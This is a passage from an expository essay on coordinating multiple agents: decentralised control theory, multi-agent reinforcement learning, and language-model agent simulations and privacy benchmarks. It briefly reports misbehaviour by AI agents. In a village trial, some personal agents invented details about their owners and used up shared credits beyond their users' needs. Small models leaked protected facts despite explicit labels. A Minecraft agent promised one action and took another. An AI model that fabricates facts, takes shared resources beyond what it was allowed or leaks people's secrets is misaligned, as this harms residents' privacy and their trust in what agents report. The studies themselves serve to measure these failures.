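| Ceiling of 7 | 0.51 |
| Full information | 1.33 |

When both ceilings are 0, the kitchen makes no sandwiches, and the managers can improve matters only by raising both ceilings together. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, note that person-by-person optimal rules, which no single agent can improve alone, can be arbitrarily worse than the best rules. For some payoffs, roughly those shaped like a smooth hill with one peak, such rules are also the best. The sandwich payoff instead has a sharp ridge where the supplies are equal, and managers who adjust their rules one at a time can get stuck anywhere along it.

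If agents that decide separately also design their rules separately, each improving its own in response to the others', they may stop at a poor combination that none of them can fix alone. Arrow avoids this by choosing the common ceiling for both managers at once.

### When an action is also a message

Neither manager's delivery affects what the other observes. Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) examines a small problem in which the first agent's action does affect what the second observes.

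Imagine a box on a long shelf. Its position $x_0$, measured from the middle, is random and follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Robot 1 sees exactly where the box is and may slide it to a new position $x_1$. Robot 2 then gets a blurred reading of $x_1$, with random error of standard deviation 1, and reaches for position $u_2$. The team wants to minimise

$$J = k^2\,\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - x_0)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(x_1 - u_2)^2].$$

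The first term is the cost of sliding the box, which rises with $k$, and the second is the cost of missing it. A controller that received both robots' observations would leave the box alone and send robot 2 to $x_0$, for a total cost of zero.

Some control engineers had conjectured that linear rules are always good enough in problems like this, with linear movements, squared penalties and bell-curve noise. Here a linear rule would have robot 1 slide the box a fixed fraction of the way towards the middle, and robot 2 reach for a fixed multiple of its reading. Witsenhausen pointed out that the conjecture had been proved only for a single station that remembers everything it has observed.

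He then described a better pair of rules. Robot 1 slides the box to $+\sigma$ if it starts to the right of the middle and to $-\sigma$ if it starts to the left. Robot 2 now has to tell apart only two possible positions, and if they are far apart it almost never confuses them. Suppose $k = 1/\sigma$, so that sliding gets cheaper as the shelf gets longer. As $\sigma$ grows, the cost of the best linear rules approaches 1, while the cost of the two-position rules approaches

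$$2\left(1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\right) \approx 0.404.$$

The advantage does not depend on extreme parameter values. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* gives a cost of 0.900 for the best linear rules and 0.520 for a variant of the two-position rules when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $k^2 = 0.1$.

Robot 1 sends no message, but robot 2 can learn from where robot 1 leaves the box because it knows the rule robot 1 follows. Başar describes a conflict in robot 1's choice between "action now" and passing on as much information as possible for later. This is the dual effect again, since robot 1 must move the box farther than it otherwise would to inform its partner.

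Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but could not find it. His computer experiments suggested that the problem has a large and possibly infinite number of stationary points, where small changes to the rules no longer help. A program that improves the rules in small steps can therefore stop at a pair much worse than the best one.

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) settled the open question of when linear rules are best. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, they are best however heavily sliding the box is penalised. If $\sigma$ is larger, they are best only when $k$ is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. The classic version of the problem has $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$, which is far below the threshold of about 1.98. Signalling through the box is therefore worthwhile when robot 1 has a lot to reveal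 and the penalty for moving the box is small.

Lu and Li also proved that below the threshold, no finite formula made of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms describes robot 1's best rule exactly. Engineers may still find a simple rule that performs almost as well.

Witsenhausen's problem helps the case for separate decisions because it shows that agents with no radio link can still inform one another through the objects they move. A household robot could always put clean cups on the left and dirty ones on the right, so that a partner with a poor camera can tell them apart. The problem also complicates the case, because the partner has to know the rule and the team has to have chosen it with the partner's camera in mind. Witsenhausen recommended treating the decision about what to communicate as part of the control problem from the start.

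### A coordinator that sees only what everyone knows

If the rules have to be chosen together, the team needs a way to search for them. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) use what they call the common-information approach, which turns the search into a problem for one decision-maker who has none of the agents' private information.

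It separates what all the agents know from what each knows alone. The common part might be a shared log, a public announcement or every observation more than two steps old. An imaginary coordinator then goes through the same steps at each moment:

1. The coordinator reads the common information and nothing else.
2. From this it computes a belief, which gives the probability of each combination of world state and private information.
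3. It gives each agent a prescription, a map from everything the agent might privately know to an action.
4. Each agent looks up its own private information in its map and takes the action listed there.
5. The agents add to the common information whatever the protocol requires, and the coordinator updates its belief.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a perfect memory, so its task is an ordinary partially observable decision problem, and standard planning methods apply. Separate agents usually lack a common belief state, which is why planning for them is so hard. Here they have one, although it is based on less information than a central controller's would be.

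The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because the coordinator's prescriptions depend only on information that all the agents share. Each agent can therefore compute the prescriptions and follow its own. An engineer can also compute them in advance and load them into the robots. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any strategy for the imaginary system with a coordinator translates into a strategy for the real team with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

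In the two-parcel example, the robots have no common information beyond the rules of the game, so the coordinator makes one choice. A map for a robot lists a route for a light parcel and a route for a heavy one. There are four such maps:

- always take route 0;
- always take route 1;
- take route 0 if light and route 1 if heavy;
- take route 1 if light and route 0 if heavy.

Each robot has four maps, so there are 16 pairs. Eight pairs succeed with probability 3/4 and the other eight with probability 1/4. The best score is therefore 3/4, which matches the limit found earlier by adding up the four conditions.

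Now suppose a label on the loading dock shows the weight of robot 1's parcel to both robots and the coordinator. The coordinator always gives robot 1 the first map. It gives robot 2 the first map if robot 1's parcel is light and the third if it is heavy. The robots now never fail, as with the one-bit message, and the coordinator never learns what robot 2 is carrying.

Common information also shortens the search for rules. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two agents share one yes-or-no observation, each has another of its own, and each picks one of two actions. A full rule covers four combinations of observations, so there are $2^4 = 16$ rules per agent and 256 pairs. The coordinator can consider each value of the shared observation separately. For each value, an agent has only four possible maps from its private observation to an action, which gives 16 pairs per value, or 32 in all.

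The saving depends on how much information the agents share. When reports arrive late, a map has to cover every sequence of observations that the others have not yet received. With yes-or-no observations and two actions, each robot has 16 possible maps for a delay of two steps, but for a delay of ten steps the number of maps has 309 digits. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator must choose entire policies without any observations, and the method no longer reduces the worst-case difficulty of planning for separate agents.

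### Learning the rules in a simulator

Exact methods like these are impractical for a furnished house. Engineers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which agents learn their rules by trial and error. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the training program uses information from the whole simulated world to improve the agents' rules. Once training ends, each agent acts only on its own observations.

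Separate choices may not add up to a good joint choice. During training, the program can estimate $Q_{tot}$, the total future reward the team can expect after a given combination of actions. But five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations, and when they act separately, none of them can search those combinations and choose for the whole team.

Value factorisation splits $Q_{tot}$ into one function per agent. Agent $i$'s function, $Q_i(\tau^i, a^i)$, scores an action $a^i$ given that agent's own history $\tau^i$. The five robots then need only 50 scores. In an early version called VDN (value decomposition network), $Q_{tot}$ is the sum of the individual scores, so it is highest when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action.

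*QMIX* (2018) introduced a more flexible method, based on the insight that a sum is more than the agents need. It is enough that raising one agent's score never lowers the team's. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes this monotonicity condition as

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \ldots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Suppose a robot scores "go to the kitchen" at 5 and "go to the bedroom" at 3. Under the monotonicity condition, going to the kitchen gives the team at least as high an estimated value as going to the bedroom, whatever the other robots do, so the robot can choose without knowing their choices.

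The function $f_s$ is a neural network called the mixing network. Its weights are never negative, which guarantees the condition, and a second set of networks computes those weights from the full state $s$ of the simulated world. After each step, the training program compares $Q_{tot}$ with the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next joint action. It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. When training ends, the engineer discards the mixing network, and each agent keeps only its own $Q_i$. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the mixing network to a manager who coordinates learning, and notes that it needs only the agents' scores, and not everything they observe, when communication is limited.

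*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that some team problems do not satisfy the condition. The parcels are one example. If both are heavy, the robots must take different routes, so the better route for robot 1 depends on which one robot 2 takes. A monotonic function has to rank robot 1's routes in the same order whichever route robot 2 takes, so it cannot give the right value to all four combinations. It may still lead to a good choice, for instance if it ranks one of the two successful combinations first and undervalues the other.

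No method of training can raise the robots' success rate above 3/4. Full information during training helps the program find good rules, but the robots cannot use that information afterward. The rules also depend on the simulator being realistic. If the simulated cabinets always open and the real ones sometimes stick, the robots may have no useful rule for a stuck door.

### Hanabi, and partners who learned different rules

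The card game Hanabi is a popular test of such rules because its players share one score but see different cards. Two to five players try to build five coloured stacks of cards, each in order from 1 to 5. As *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) describes the game, players cannot see their own cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to tell a teammate about the colour or number of their cards. The team starts with eight hint tokens and recovers one when it discards. Three wrong plays end the game, and the maximum score is 25.

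A hint such as "this card is red" conveys little by itself, so players agree on conventions for what a hint implies beyond its literal content. One pair might agree that any hint about colour means "play your newest card" and any hint about number means "discard your oldest". The partner can then make a good move without knowing exactly what the card is.

Another pair could agree on the opposite code and do equally well. If a player from the first pair teams up with one from the second, they will misread each other, even though both follow their rules perfectly and every hint is literally true. A hint meant to save a turn makes the partner throw away a card the team may need. A hint to discard leads the partner to play a card that probably doesn't fit, and three such mistakes end the game.

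Programs trained only with copies of themselves can come close to the maximum score and still do very badly with partners from another training run. Training gives them no reason to choose one arbitrary code over an equivalent one, so separate runs can settle on different codes. Nobody wrote these conventions down, so a new partner can't look them up. A high score among copies is therefore poor evidence that an agent can work with a different manufacturer's robot or with a visitor to the house.

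In recent work, language models play Hanabi using general knowledge of the game and of how people use hints, rather than a code learned over many games with the same partner. *LLM-Hanabi* tests whether a model can infer the reason behind a partner's hint. Hanabi suits this test because its players, unlike poker players, have no motive to deceive each other. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) also uses the game to study how language models reason about what others know, as a more demanding alternative to static psychological tests.

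Two language-model agents may cooperate well in Hanabi because both can work out why a player would give a particular hint, a skill that should carry over to new partners. They may also cooperate well because they are copies of one model with the same habits, in which case their success may not carry over. Only games between different models can separate the two explanations, so a score from identical players is of limited use for predicting how a mixed team will perform.

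### Central control over rules

An engineer who lets agents decide separately can still keep central control over their rules, as the planner in a Dec-POMDP does. The engineer can decide what each agent must report, test the rules in a simulator and replace them if they work badly. But the engineer gives up control over individual actions. No one at the centre knows the full state of the house at a given moment, or can order a robot to stop reaching for a cup that its partner is about to take.

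The centre can also revise the rules while the agents work. Arrow considers managers who each send a short signal about their supplies, and the centre replies with a new ceiling. Suppose the bread and cheese managers report only whether they have more than 5 units. The centre should then set the ceiling at 7 if both do, about 2.9 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. These two one-bit reports raise the expected gain from 0.69 to 0.96, out of a possible 1.33. The managers still decide how much to send by applying the ceiling to supplies that only they can see.

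For language-model agents, the rules are the model, its instructions and the code around it. They leave much more room for interpretation than a ceiling or a table of actions. An instruction to "help your partner when needed" can cover situations its author never imagined, but two agents may apply it differently, and the designer cannot check every case beforehand. A stricter rule is easier to test but more likely to fail in a situation it doesn't cover.

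The designer also has to make sure that all the agents use the same rules. Suppose an update reverses the meaning of the left and right sides of the cup shelf, and the engineer installs it on one robot a day before the other. For that day the robots are like the mismatched Hanabi players, and one will serve drinks in cups that the other set aside for washing.

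## The case for keeping the boundaries on purpose

Engineers who pool information and those who fix rules in advance both treat private information as a drawback. Other designers keep data boundaries on purpose, even where one program could easily read every agent's records. Some of them simulate societies to learn how separate minds behave, and a simulation may mislead them if one author knows every character's secrets. Others build agents that work for particular people and may store a diagnosis or salary figure that nobody else has a right to read.

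Validity is hardly a concern for two robots that tidy a house, because nobody minds if they do it in an unrealistic way. But ownership matters as soon as the robots or assistants in a house work for different residents.

### One author or two

In an omniscient simulation, one model writes every character's part and sees all their private information. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with simulations in which each character has its own model. It uses Sotopia, a platform with 40 characters and 90 social scenarios. In one scenario, both characters know that an antique chair is for sale at $100, but only the buyer's prompt contains the goal of getting it for $80.

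Zhou and colleagues ran the scenarios in three ways:

- **Script:** one model receives both characters' goals and writes the whole conversation at once.
- **Separate agents:** two models take turns to speak, and neither receives the other character's goal.
- **Mind readers:** two models take turns to speak, and each also receives the other character's goal.

Zhou and colleagues included the mind readers because a script differs from separate agents in two ways. It has a single author, and that author has access to both characters' goals. They ran 450 conversations for each model and method, and GPT-4 scored the characters from 0 to 10 on how well they achieved their goals.

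| Method | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mind readers | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Giving the agents each other's goals closed almost 90% of the gap between separate agents and scripts with Mixtral, but only a third of it with GPT-3.5. Most of the script's advantage with GPT-3.5 therefore came from having a single author.

Two of the tasks suggest why. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a private list of friends, with their hobbies and employers. Mind readers did about as well as scripts, and both did much better than separate agents. In the other task, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and mind readers did significantly worse than scripts. Knowing the seller's target doesn't make a buyer accept it, but a single author can write that the two agree. Scripted negotiations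 ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents.

The scripted characters also spoke as if they knew things only the author knew. In one script, a guest who has just met another asks whether he knows Jacob, the only friend on both their lists. On average, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through scripted conversations and 39% of the way through conversations between separate agents.

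Human raters nevertheless found the scripts much more natural. Separate agents were wordy and repetitive, and asking them to be brief did not easily fix this. Researchers who judged simulations by how well they read would therefore tend to choose the method that misrepresents what each character could know.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether separate agents could learn from scripts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and had it play single characters again. Raters no longer found it less natural than the scripts, and its average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93. But it improved at haggling mainly by being agreeable, with 93% of negotiations ending in a sale, and it barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to name a friend early without any way of knowing which name was right. (An appendix table of scores for these two tasks shows the reverse pattern,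 possibly because of a labelling error, so the contrast between the tasks is less certain than the overall rise.)

The separate agents could also see some of each other's private information. In Zhou and colleagues' sample prompt, the model playing one party guest is given the other guest's background and his secret, that he descends from a wealthy oil tycoon. The prompt leaves out only the other guest's goal and friend list.

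Readers cannot always tell which method a study used. Zhou and colleagues examined the code for the simulated town of Smallville and found that an early version generated conversations much like a script, while a later version used a different method. They recommend that researchers publish a "simulation card" that describes, among other things, what information each agent can see.

### Models that recognise the experiment

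GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are far weaker than current models, and nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on newer ones. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) comes closest. It audits 576 simulation studies and reruns five of them with changes to the design.

One of the five studies tested balance theory, which predicts that friendships and enmities among three people settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original study, every agent received a full list of who was friends with whom. In the rerun, the agents had to work this out from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

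This may not be an effect of private information. When the researchers introduced their changes step by step, replacing the list with conversation made a negligible difference by itself. The balanced share fell by 14 percentage points once they also gave the agents varied personal profiles, and by 26 once they also hid the purpose of the experiment. In the original design, agents often cited balance theory in their reasoning, so the models seem to have been reproducing a theory from their training data.

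Many other simulations carry the same risk. The researchers showed six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from the 576 studies and asked them to infer what each study was about. The models were right 65.2% of the time. They recognised about 84% of strategic games and social dilemmas, but only a quarter of open-ended agent societies. That last category is the closest to Smallville, though it had just ten studies. Separate records are therefore not enough to make a simulation valid, because a model without access to the other characters' secrets may still be able to predict the expected result.

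### Guessing what someone hasn't said

People can't read one another's minds, but they often make good guesses. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can do the same. Its 1,225 scenarios are based on film and television scripts, with new characters and changes to other details that might let a model recognise the plot. Each character has goals, and some also have private information.

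In an example based on the sitcom *Friends*, Monica is secretly taking a gym course, and Chandler has found a photo of her in a gym. The two agents talk, and the agent playing Chandler then has to pick Monica's secret from four options, which include the gym course and adopting a monkey. Agents are supposed to infer such secrets without asking outright.

Mou and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4o needs to improve at this. But the test can't fully separate reasoning from secrecy, because a wrong answer may mean that one agent reasoned badly or that the other kept its secret well. An omniscient script would avoid this problem because its author already knows about the gym course, but for the same reason it couldn't test whether agents can make such inferences.

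### An agent for each person

People's ownership of their information is a reason to keep boundaries between agents even when realism doesn't matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task under Information Asymmetry*, describe iAgents, a system that gives each person an agent that can access only that person's information. They rule out collecting all the information in one place because it is sensitive and private.

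The agents decide what to ask by keeping a written plan, a method that Liu and colleagues call InfoNav. Suppose that the agents of Alice and Bob have to find the longest activity on either person's schedule:

1. Alice's agent lists the facts it needs, such as the longest activity on each schedule, and marks them all as unknown.
2. Before each message, it checks which facts are still missing. It looks up what it can in Alice's records and asks Bob's agent for the rest.
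3. It fills in the plan as replies arrive, while Bob's agent does the same with its own plan.
4. At the end, the agents compare their plans, discard facts that conflict, and work out the answer from what remains.

If Bob's agent doesn't have a fact, it can start a separate conversation with Charlie's agent. When there are many messages, each agent can search both the exact records and summaries of past conversations. The plan also guides disclosure, because an agent looks up and sends what the question requires. But the plan has no way to mark a fact as secret.

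Liu and colleagues tested iAgents on InformativeBench, a set of five tasks in which the necessary facts are spread across several people. The scores are percentages, and the last two tasks give credit for partly correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a detail about people's tastes hidden in their conversations | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Combine clues from the first season of *Friends* | 57.9 | 35.7 |
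| Count the clashes between two schedules | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| Find the longest activity among six people | 51.0 | 18.0 |
| Find the free time that six people share | 22.8 | 12.3 |

In the *Friends* task, which has 140 characters, the ability to contact further agents raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, while InfoNav added only 0.8. In the other four tasks, which involve at most six people, InfoNav added between 15 and 26 points. Agents in small groups mostly need help keeping track of what they still have to ask, while those in a large network first have to find whoever has the information.

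These scores don't measure how much the boundaries lower performance, because the main results include no run in which one agent reads everyone's information. A model from 2024 might well make mistakes with six schedules even with all of them in its prompt.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of adding an instruction to protect privacy. On the *Friends* task, agents running on GPT-3.5 began to use vague words such as "somebody", and accuracy fell from 35.7% to 31.0%. The percentages for this task are all consistent with a test of 126 questions. If that was the test's size, accuracy fell by only six questions, which could easily be chance.

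### Who may be told

Personal assistants also receive questions from people other than their owners. If Bob asks Charlie's assistant about Alice's medical appointment, the assistant has to find out what Charlie knows about it and then decide whether it may tell Bob. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested both steps in a simulation of 50 people over 15 days.

Their simulator uses a visibility matrix to control who learns of each event. A simplified version might look like this:

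| Event | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public holiday | yes | yes | yes |
| An announcement at Alice and Bob's workplace | yes | yes | no |
| A dinner shared by Alice and Charlie | yes | no | yes |
| A secret of Alice's | yes | no | no |

Charlie's assistant receives the events marked "yes" in Charlie's column and the conversations Charlie took part in. If Alice tells Charlie her secret over dinner, that conversation adds it to Charlie's records. The simulator logs all of this, so Zhang and Ma can trace where a fact came from and who has seen it.

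Their abstention test checks whether an assistant admits that it doesn't know. If Alice mentioned the time of her appointment but not the cost, the assistant should answer a question about the time and decline one about the cost. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 78% on this test when the researchers put the relevant conversations in its prompt. It scored 36% when it had to rely on MemSearch, a program that searches stored conversations. (The format of the prompt may explain part of the difference, as it did for another search program.)

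The permission test has 73 requests that the assistant should decline and 71 that it should answer. If $P$ is the share of forbidden requests on which it withholds the fact, and $U$ is the share of permitted requests that it answers correctly, its score is

$$F = \frac{2PU}{P+U}.$$

An assistant that always refuses has $U = 0$ and one that always answers has $P = 0$, so both score zero. An assistant that answers every permitted request but withholds only 6% of forbidden facts scores about 11%.

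Zhang and Ma tested five open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When the relevant conversations were in the prompt, the models revealed the protected fact in 75% to 99% of the cases where they should have withheld it. With ordinary memory programs, they leaked it at most 19% of the time, mainly because they didn't have it. Only 0.6% of the responses that kept the secret were refusals on grounds of permission. Most were some version of "I don't know", so a test that counted only leaks would have made the models seem better at protecting secrets than they were.

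Zhang and Ma also labeled each item in the prompt as allowed or denied, but the models still revealed between 71% and 99% of the forbidden facts. In a separate test, telling one of the models who was asking or how close that person was to the owner made no clear difference.

The models were small enough to run on a home device, and larger ones may do better. Putting a secret in a small model's prompt and telling the model to keep it gives almost no protection, so the harness has to check permission before the secret reaches the prompt. A central controller built on such a model would be especially risky, because its prompt could contain every resident's secrets.

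### A village of personal agents

In June 2026, residents of a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, tried out personal agents in daily life. Cosmos Institute, which trains people who build AI, ran the experiment with Edge City, the organisation behind the village. The village's newsletter, Edge Esmeralda (2026), had announced that more than 500 people would stay there over four weeks, with about 150 on site at any time. The institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the trial ended up with 239 agents.

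The organisers gave each resident a separate agent with its own memory. They had considered one central AI for the whole village, which would have been simpler, but they hoped residents would trust a separate agent more and so tell it more. Residents could also ask the chatbot they normally used for a summary of the information it had about them, delete anything they wanted to keep private, and give the rest to their village agent.

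The agents arranged introductions through a service called Index Network. Residents told their agents what they were looking for, such as a co-founder, advice on moving or a home for an 85-pound dog. Index looked for possible matches, and the two residents' agents then negotiated. An agent could ask a question, demand evidence, suggest a different reason to meet, or reject the proposal. Both agents had to agree before the residents heard about the proposed introduction. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate.

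Index identified 9,688 possible connections from 505 such requests. It showed residents 572 of these (about 6%), and they accepted 147 (about a quarter), meaning that the people involved started chatting. Most negotiations ended within two exchanges. When both sides accepted, the agents typically needed about five seconds, while the people took a median of 20 hours from discovery to both saying yes.

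Each person had a separate agent, but the system still pooled some information, because Index held the residents' profiles and intentions and searched them for matches. It offered an incognito mode for sensitive matters such as grief, which made up about 4% of the requests. The trial is better evidence for a mixed design, in which a shared service suggests matches and personal agents decide, than for agents with no common record.

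It is also hard to say how well the system worked, because the organisers had no comparison group and counted chats rather than lasting friendships or collaborations. Some agents invented details about their owners, which a privacy rule would not prevent. Others used up the village's shared credits while serving their own users. Cosmos Institute wants to compare personal agents with a central coordinator and with a layered system in a future trial.

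### Sharing only what the task needs

Critics argue that deliberate boundaries make cooperation worse, because an agent can't act on a fact that its partner keeps private. In Zhou and colleagues' mutual-friend task, agents did much better when they could read each other's lists, which supports the objection. Better matches may also have gone unnoticed in the village because residents kept part of what they wanted to themselves.

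Defenders reply that agents can share some facts without sharing everything. The two robots with parcels needed only one bit to succeed every time. Two assistants arranging a meeting can likewise exchange free times without showing their owners' calendars. Suppose each owner is free in half of the day's slots, independently of the other. If one assistant proposes its owner's free slots one at a time, each has an even chance of suiting the other owner, so the assistants will need about two proposals on average.

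*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests this kind of selective disclosure. Each agent has some items it may share and others it must protect, and it can speak in public or in private. One prompting method has the agent check four things before every message: what it still needs, what it can offer, which channel to use, and whether the message would give away a protected item. Another uses a separate call to the model to analyse what the other agents intend and believe. Zhang and Ma found that small models ignored even explicit labels, which is a reason to test such methods carefully.

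Selective disclosure can still leak information. Saying "I can't discuss Alice's appointment" confirms that Alice has one. Someone who proposes every slot in the day learns exactly when the other person is busy, even though each answer seems harmless by itself. Liu and colleagues consider absolute privacy impractical because agents that reveal nothing can't solve problems together.

An agent that is allowed to share a fact may still not pass it on, because it may overlook the fact or gain by withholding it.

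A central controller can work within these boundaries, but they limit what it can take into account. In a shared house, a controller could schedule the cleaning from a list of the hours when each room is free, without reading anyone's calendar. If one resident works nights and sleeps until noon, the list can mark the bedroom as occupied without giving the reason. But unless the list also marks the hallway outside as a quiet area, the controller may send the vacuum cleaner there at nine in the morning.

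## Whether word of mouth is enough to coordinate a simulated town

Agents that keep their memories private have to coordinate through what they tell one another and what they see. People who favor letting each agent decide separately expect this to work well enough with nobody in charge. Those who favor pooling information expect news to travel slowly, fail to reach some agents and change as it spreads. Simulated towns are a good place to test these predictions because the software logs every conversation, so researchers can trace how each resident learned a fact.

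### A party and a candidate

For two game days in Smallville, the town of 25 characters with separate memories, Park and colleagues followed the news of Isabella's Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe and of Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam knew about his candidacy. When the researchers asked all 25 characters at the end, thirteen knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy.

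A language model may produce a yes answer even when nobody told the character the news, so the researchers searched the memory stream of every character that answered yes for the conversation in which it had heard the news. They always found one, but they did not check the other answers. Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard that Sam was running, yet when asked about the election he said he hadn't been following it closely. More than eight characters may therefore have heard the news.

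Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests, gathering materials and getting help with the decorations. Twelve other characters heard about the party, and five came. The researchers interviewed the seven who didn't come. Three had other commitments, such as Rajiv's upcoming show. The other four said they were interested, but they had made no plan to go.

### Hearing, remembering and acting

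To attend the party, a resident has to hear about it, remember it when planning the day, and then go. Half of the 24 possible guests apparently never heard about it, although by the end they had plenty of acquaintances who could have told them. The share of pairs of residents who knew of each other rose from 17% to 74%, so the average resident went from about four acquaintances to about eighteen.

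Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested how the number of acquaintances each resident has affects the spread of the party invitation. Itkin asked the language model DeepSeek whether characters would pass the invitation on and whether they would attend, then fitted a formula to each kind of answer so that a laptop could simulate the party without further calls to a model. With about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 of the 25 residents heard about the party and 4.5 came, close to the original 13 and 5. With four acquaintances about 7 heard, and with ten about 19. When every informed resident could talk to everyone, all 25 heard. Itkin didn't have Smallville's real network and chose six as a plausible number, so the close match is weak evidence that the formulas are right. The wide range is more informative, because it shows that when residents are equally willing to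 talk, news can still reach anywhere from about a quarter of the town to all of it, depending on how many people each resident can talk to.

Some characters heard about the party but did not reliably remember it or attend. When the researchers asked Tom Moreno about it, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved his memory of that arrangement but not of the invitation. Forgetting may also explain why four interested guests stayed away. An interview question that mentions the party gives memories of it a high relevance score, but a character planning an ordinary morning gets no such cue. Another possible explanation is that the guests expressed interest only to be polite. Park and colleagues found the characters overly cooperative, and Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, even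 one for a professional networking event.

Three guests missed the party because they had other commitments. Rajiv, for example, knew about it but preferred to work on his show, which was a reasonable use of the information he had. A central organiser could have raised attendance by sending him to the café, but at the expense of his own goal.

If Isabella had reached all 24 residents and the same proportion had come, she would have had ten guests instead of five, so better communication alone would still not have brought most of the town to the party. This estimate is based on a single two-day run that cost thousands of dollars, and *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) describes the party experiment as a proof of concept.

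### Thirty villagers with one goal

A party is fairly easy to coordinate because Isabella chooses the time and place, and each guest can decide whether to come without knowing who else will. Dividing up work is harder because the most useful job for one agent depends on what the others are doing.

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the company Altera studied this in the video game Minecraft. They put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. The agents all had the same personality, knowledge of where to find farmland and minerals, and goal of surviving together and running an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, a language model chose a subgoal for each agent. Another model then inferred each agent's job from its recent subgoals.

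The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their jobs. Their actions matched their jobs, with farmers gathering seeds and preparing land, for example, and guards building fences. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, which builds profiles of other agents, the agents tended to choose the same jobs as one another and kept changing them.

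Agents evidently divide work better when they have information about their peers. But the villagers didn't depend on word of mouth as much as Isabella's guests did. The prompt for choosing a subgoal included summaries of what other agents were doing, and each agent's description included an instruction to tell others what it was doing. Removing the module took away these summaries, whether their information came from conversation or from sight. The experiment therefore can't show how well the villagers would have done with conversation alone.

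It also can't show whether they needed a common goal, because Ahn and colleagues changed the goal but never removed it. Some agents became scouts and strategists when the goal was a military society, and some became curators and collectors when it was an artistic village. The researchers measured the variety of jobs, not how much food or equipment the village produced. Variety is an imperfect substitute for measuring output, since a village with ten professions may still have too few farmers.

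More conversation isn't always better. Altera's post *What is Project Sid?* reports that agents advanced fastest through the game's technology when they communicated less and focused on their own goals. But agents that focused too much on their own goals failed at tasks that required collaboration.

### A law that reaches everyone

Another Minecraft experiment comes closer to comparing conversation with central coordination. Every two minutes, 25 villagers had 20 seconds to put part of their belongings into a community chest, and a written constitution set this tax at 20%. Three other agents campaigned for a higher or lower rate. Halfway through, an "election manager" agent turned the villagers' opinions into amendments, held a vote and sent everyone the new constitution.

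In a run with campaigners against the tax, the villagers voted to lower the rate to between 5% and 10%, and the average payment fell from about 20% to 9%. In other runs, Ahn and colleagues kept the constitution fixed whatever the villagers said about it, and payments stayed the same. Conversation changed what the villagers wanted, but they paid a different amount only when everyone received a new rule.

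This supports Ahn and colleagues' view that communication between pairs becomes slow and "lossy" in a large society, and that shared rules work better. But the campaigners asked villagers to change the law, not to ignore it, so the experiment doesn't show that conversation could never have organised a tax. The election manager also had much less power than a central controller, because it read only the opinions villagers submitted, and each villager still decided how much to put in the chest. The experiment is better evidence for a shared notice than for central control.

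Putting someone in charge may not help much if the orders travel by word of mouth. Altera describes a simulation in which a queen gives tasks to managers, who pass them on to workers. If one agent fails to communicate, the group's actions move further and further from the original goal.

Agents can also say one thing and do another. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The part of Abby's program that handles conversation answers "Sure thing!", while the part that chooses actions sends her to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. To prevent this, Ahn and colleagues have one module make each decision and pass it to the modules for speech and action. This makes promises more reliable without giving any agent access to another's memory.

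### What people pass on

How fast news spreads is a poor measure of whether the spread is useful. Altera's co-founder Robert Yang says in an interview in *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025) there is no agreed way to measure how well agents spread culture. An agent that convinces everybody of an idea might be spreading misinformation.

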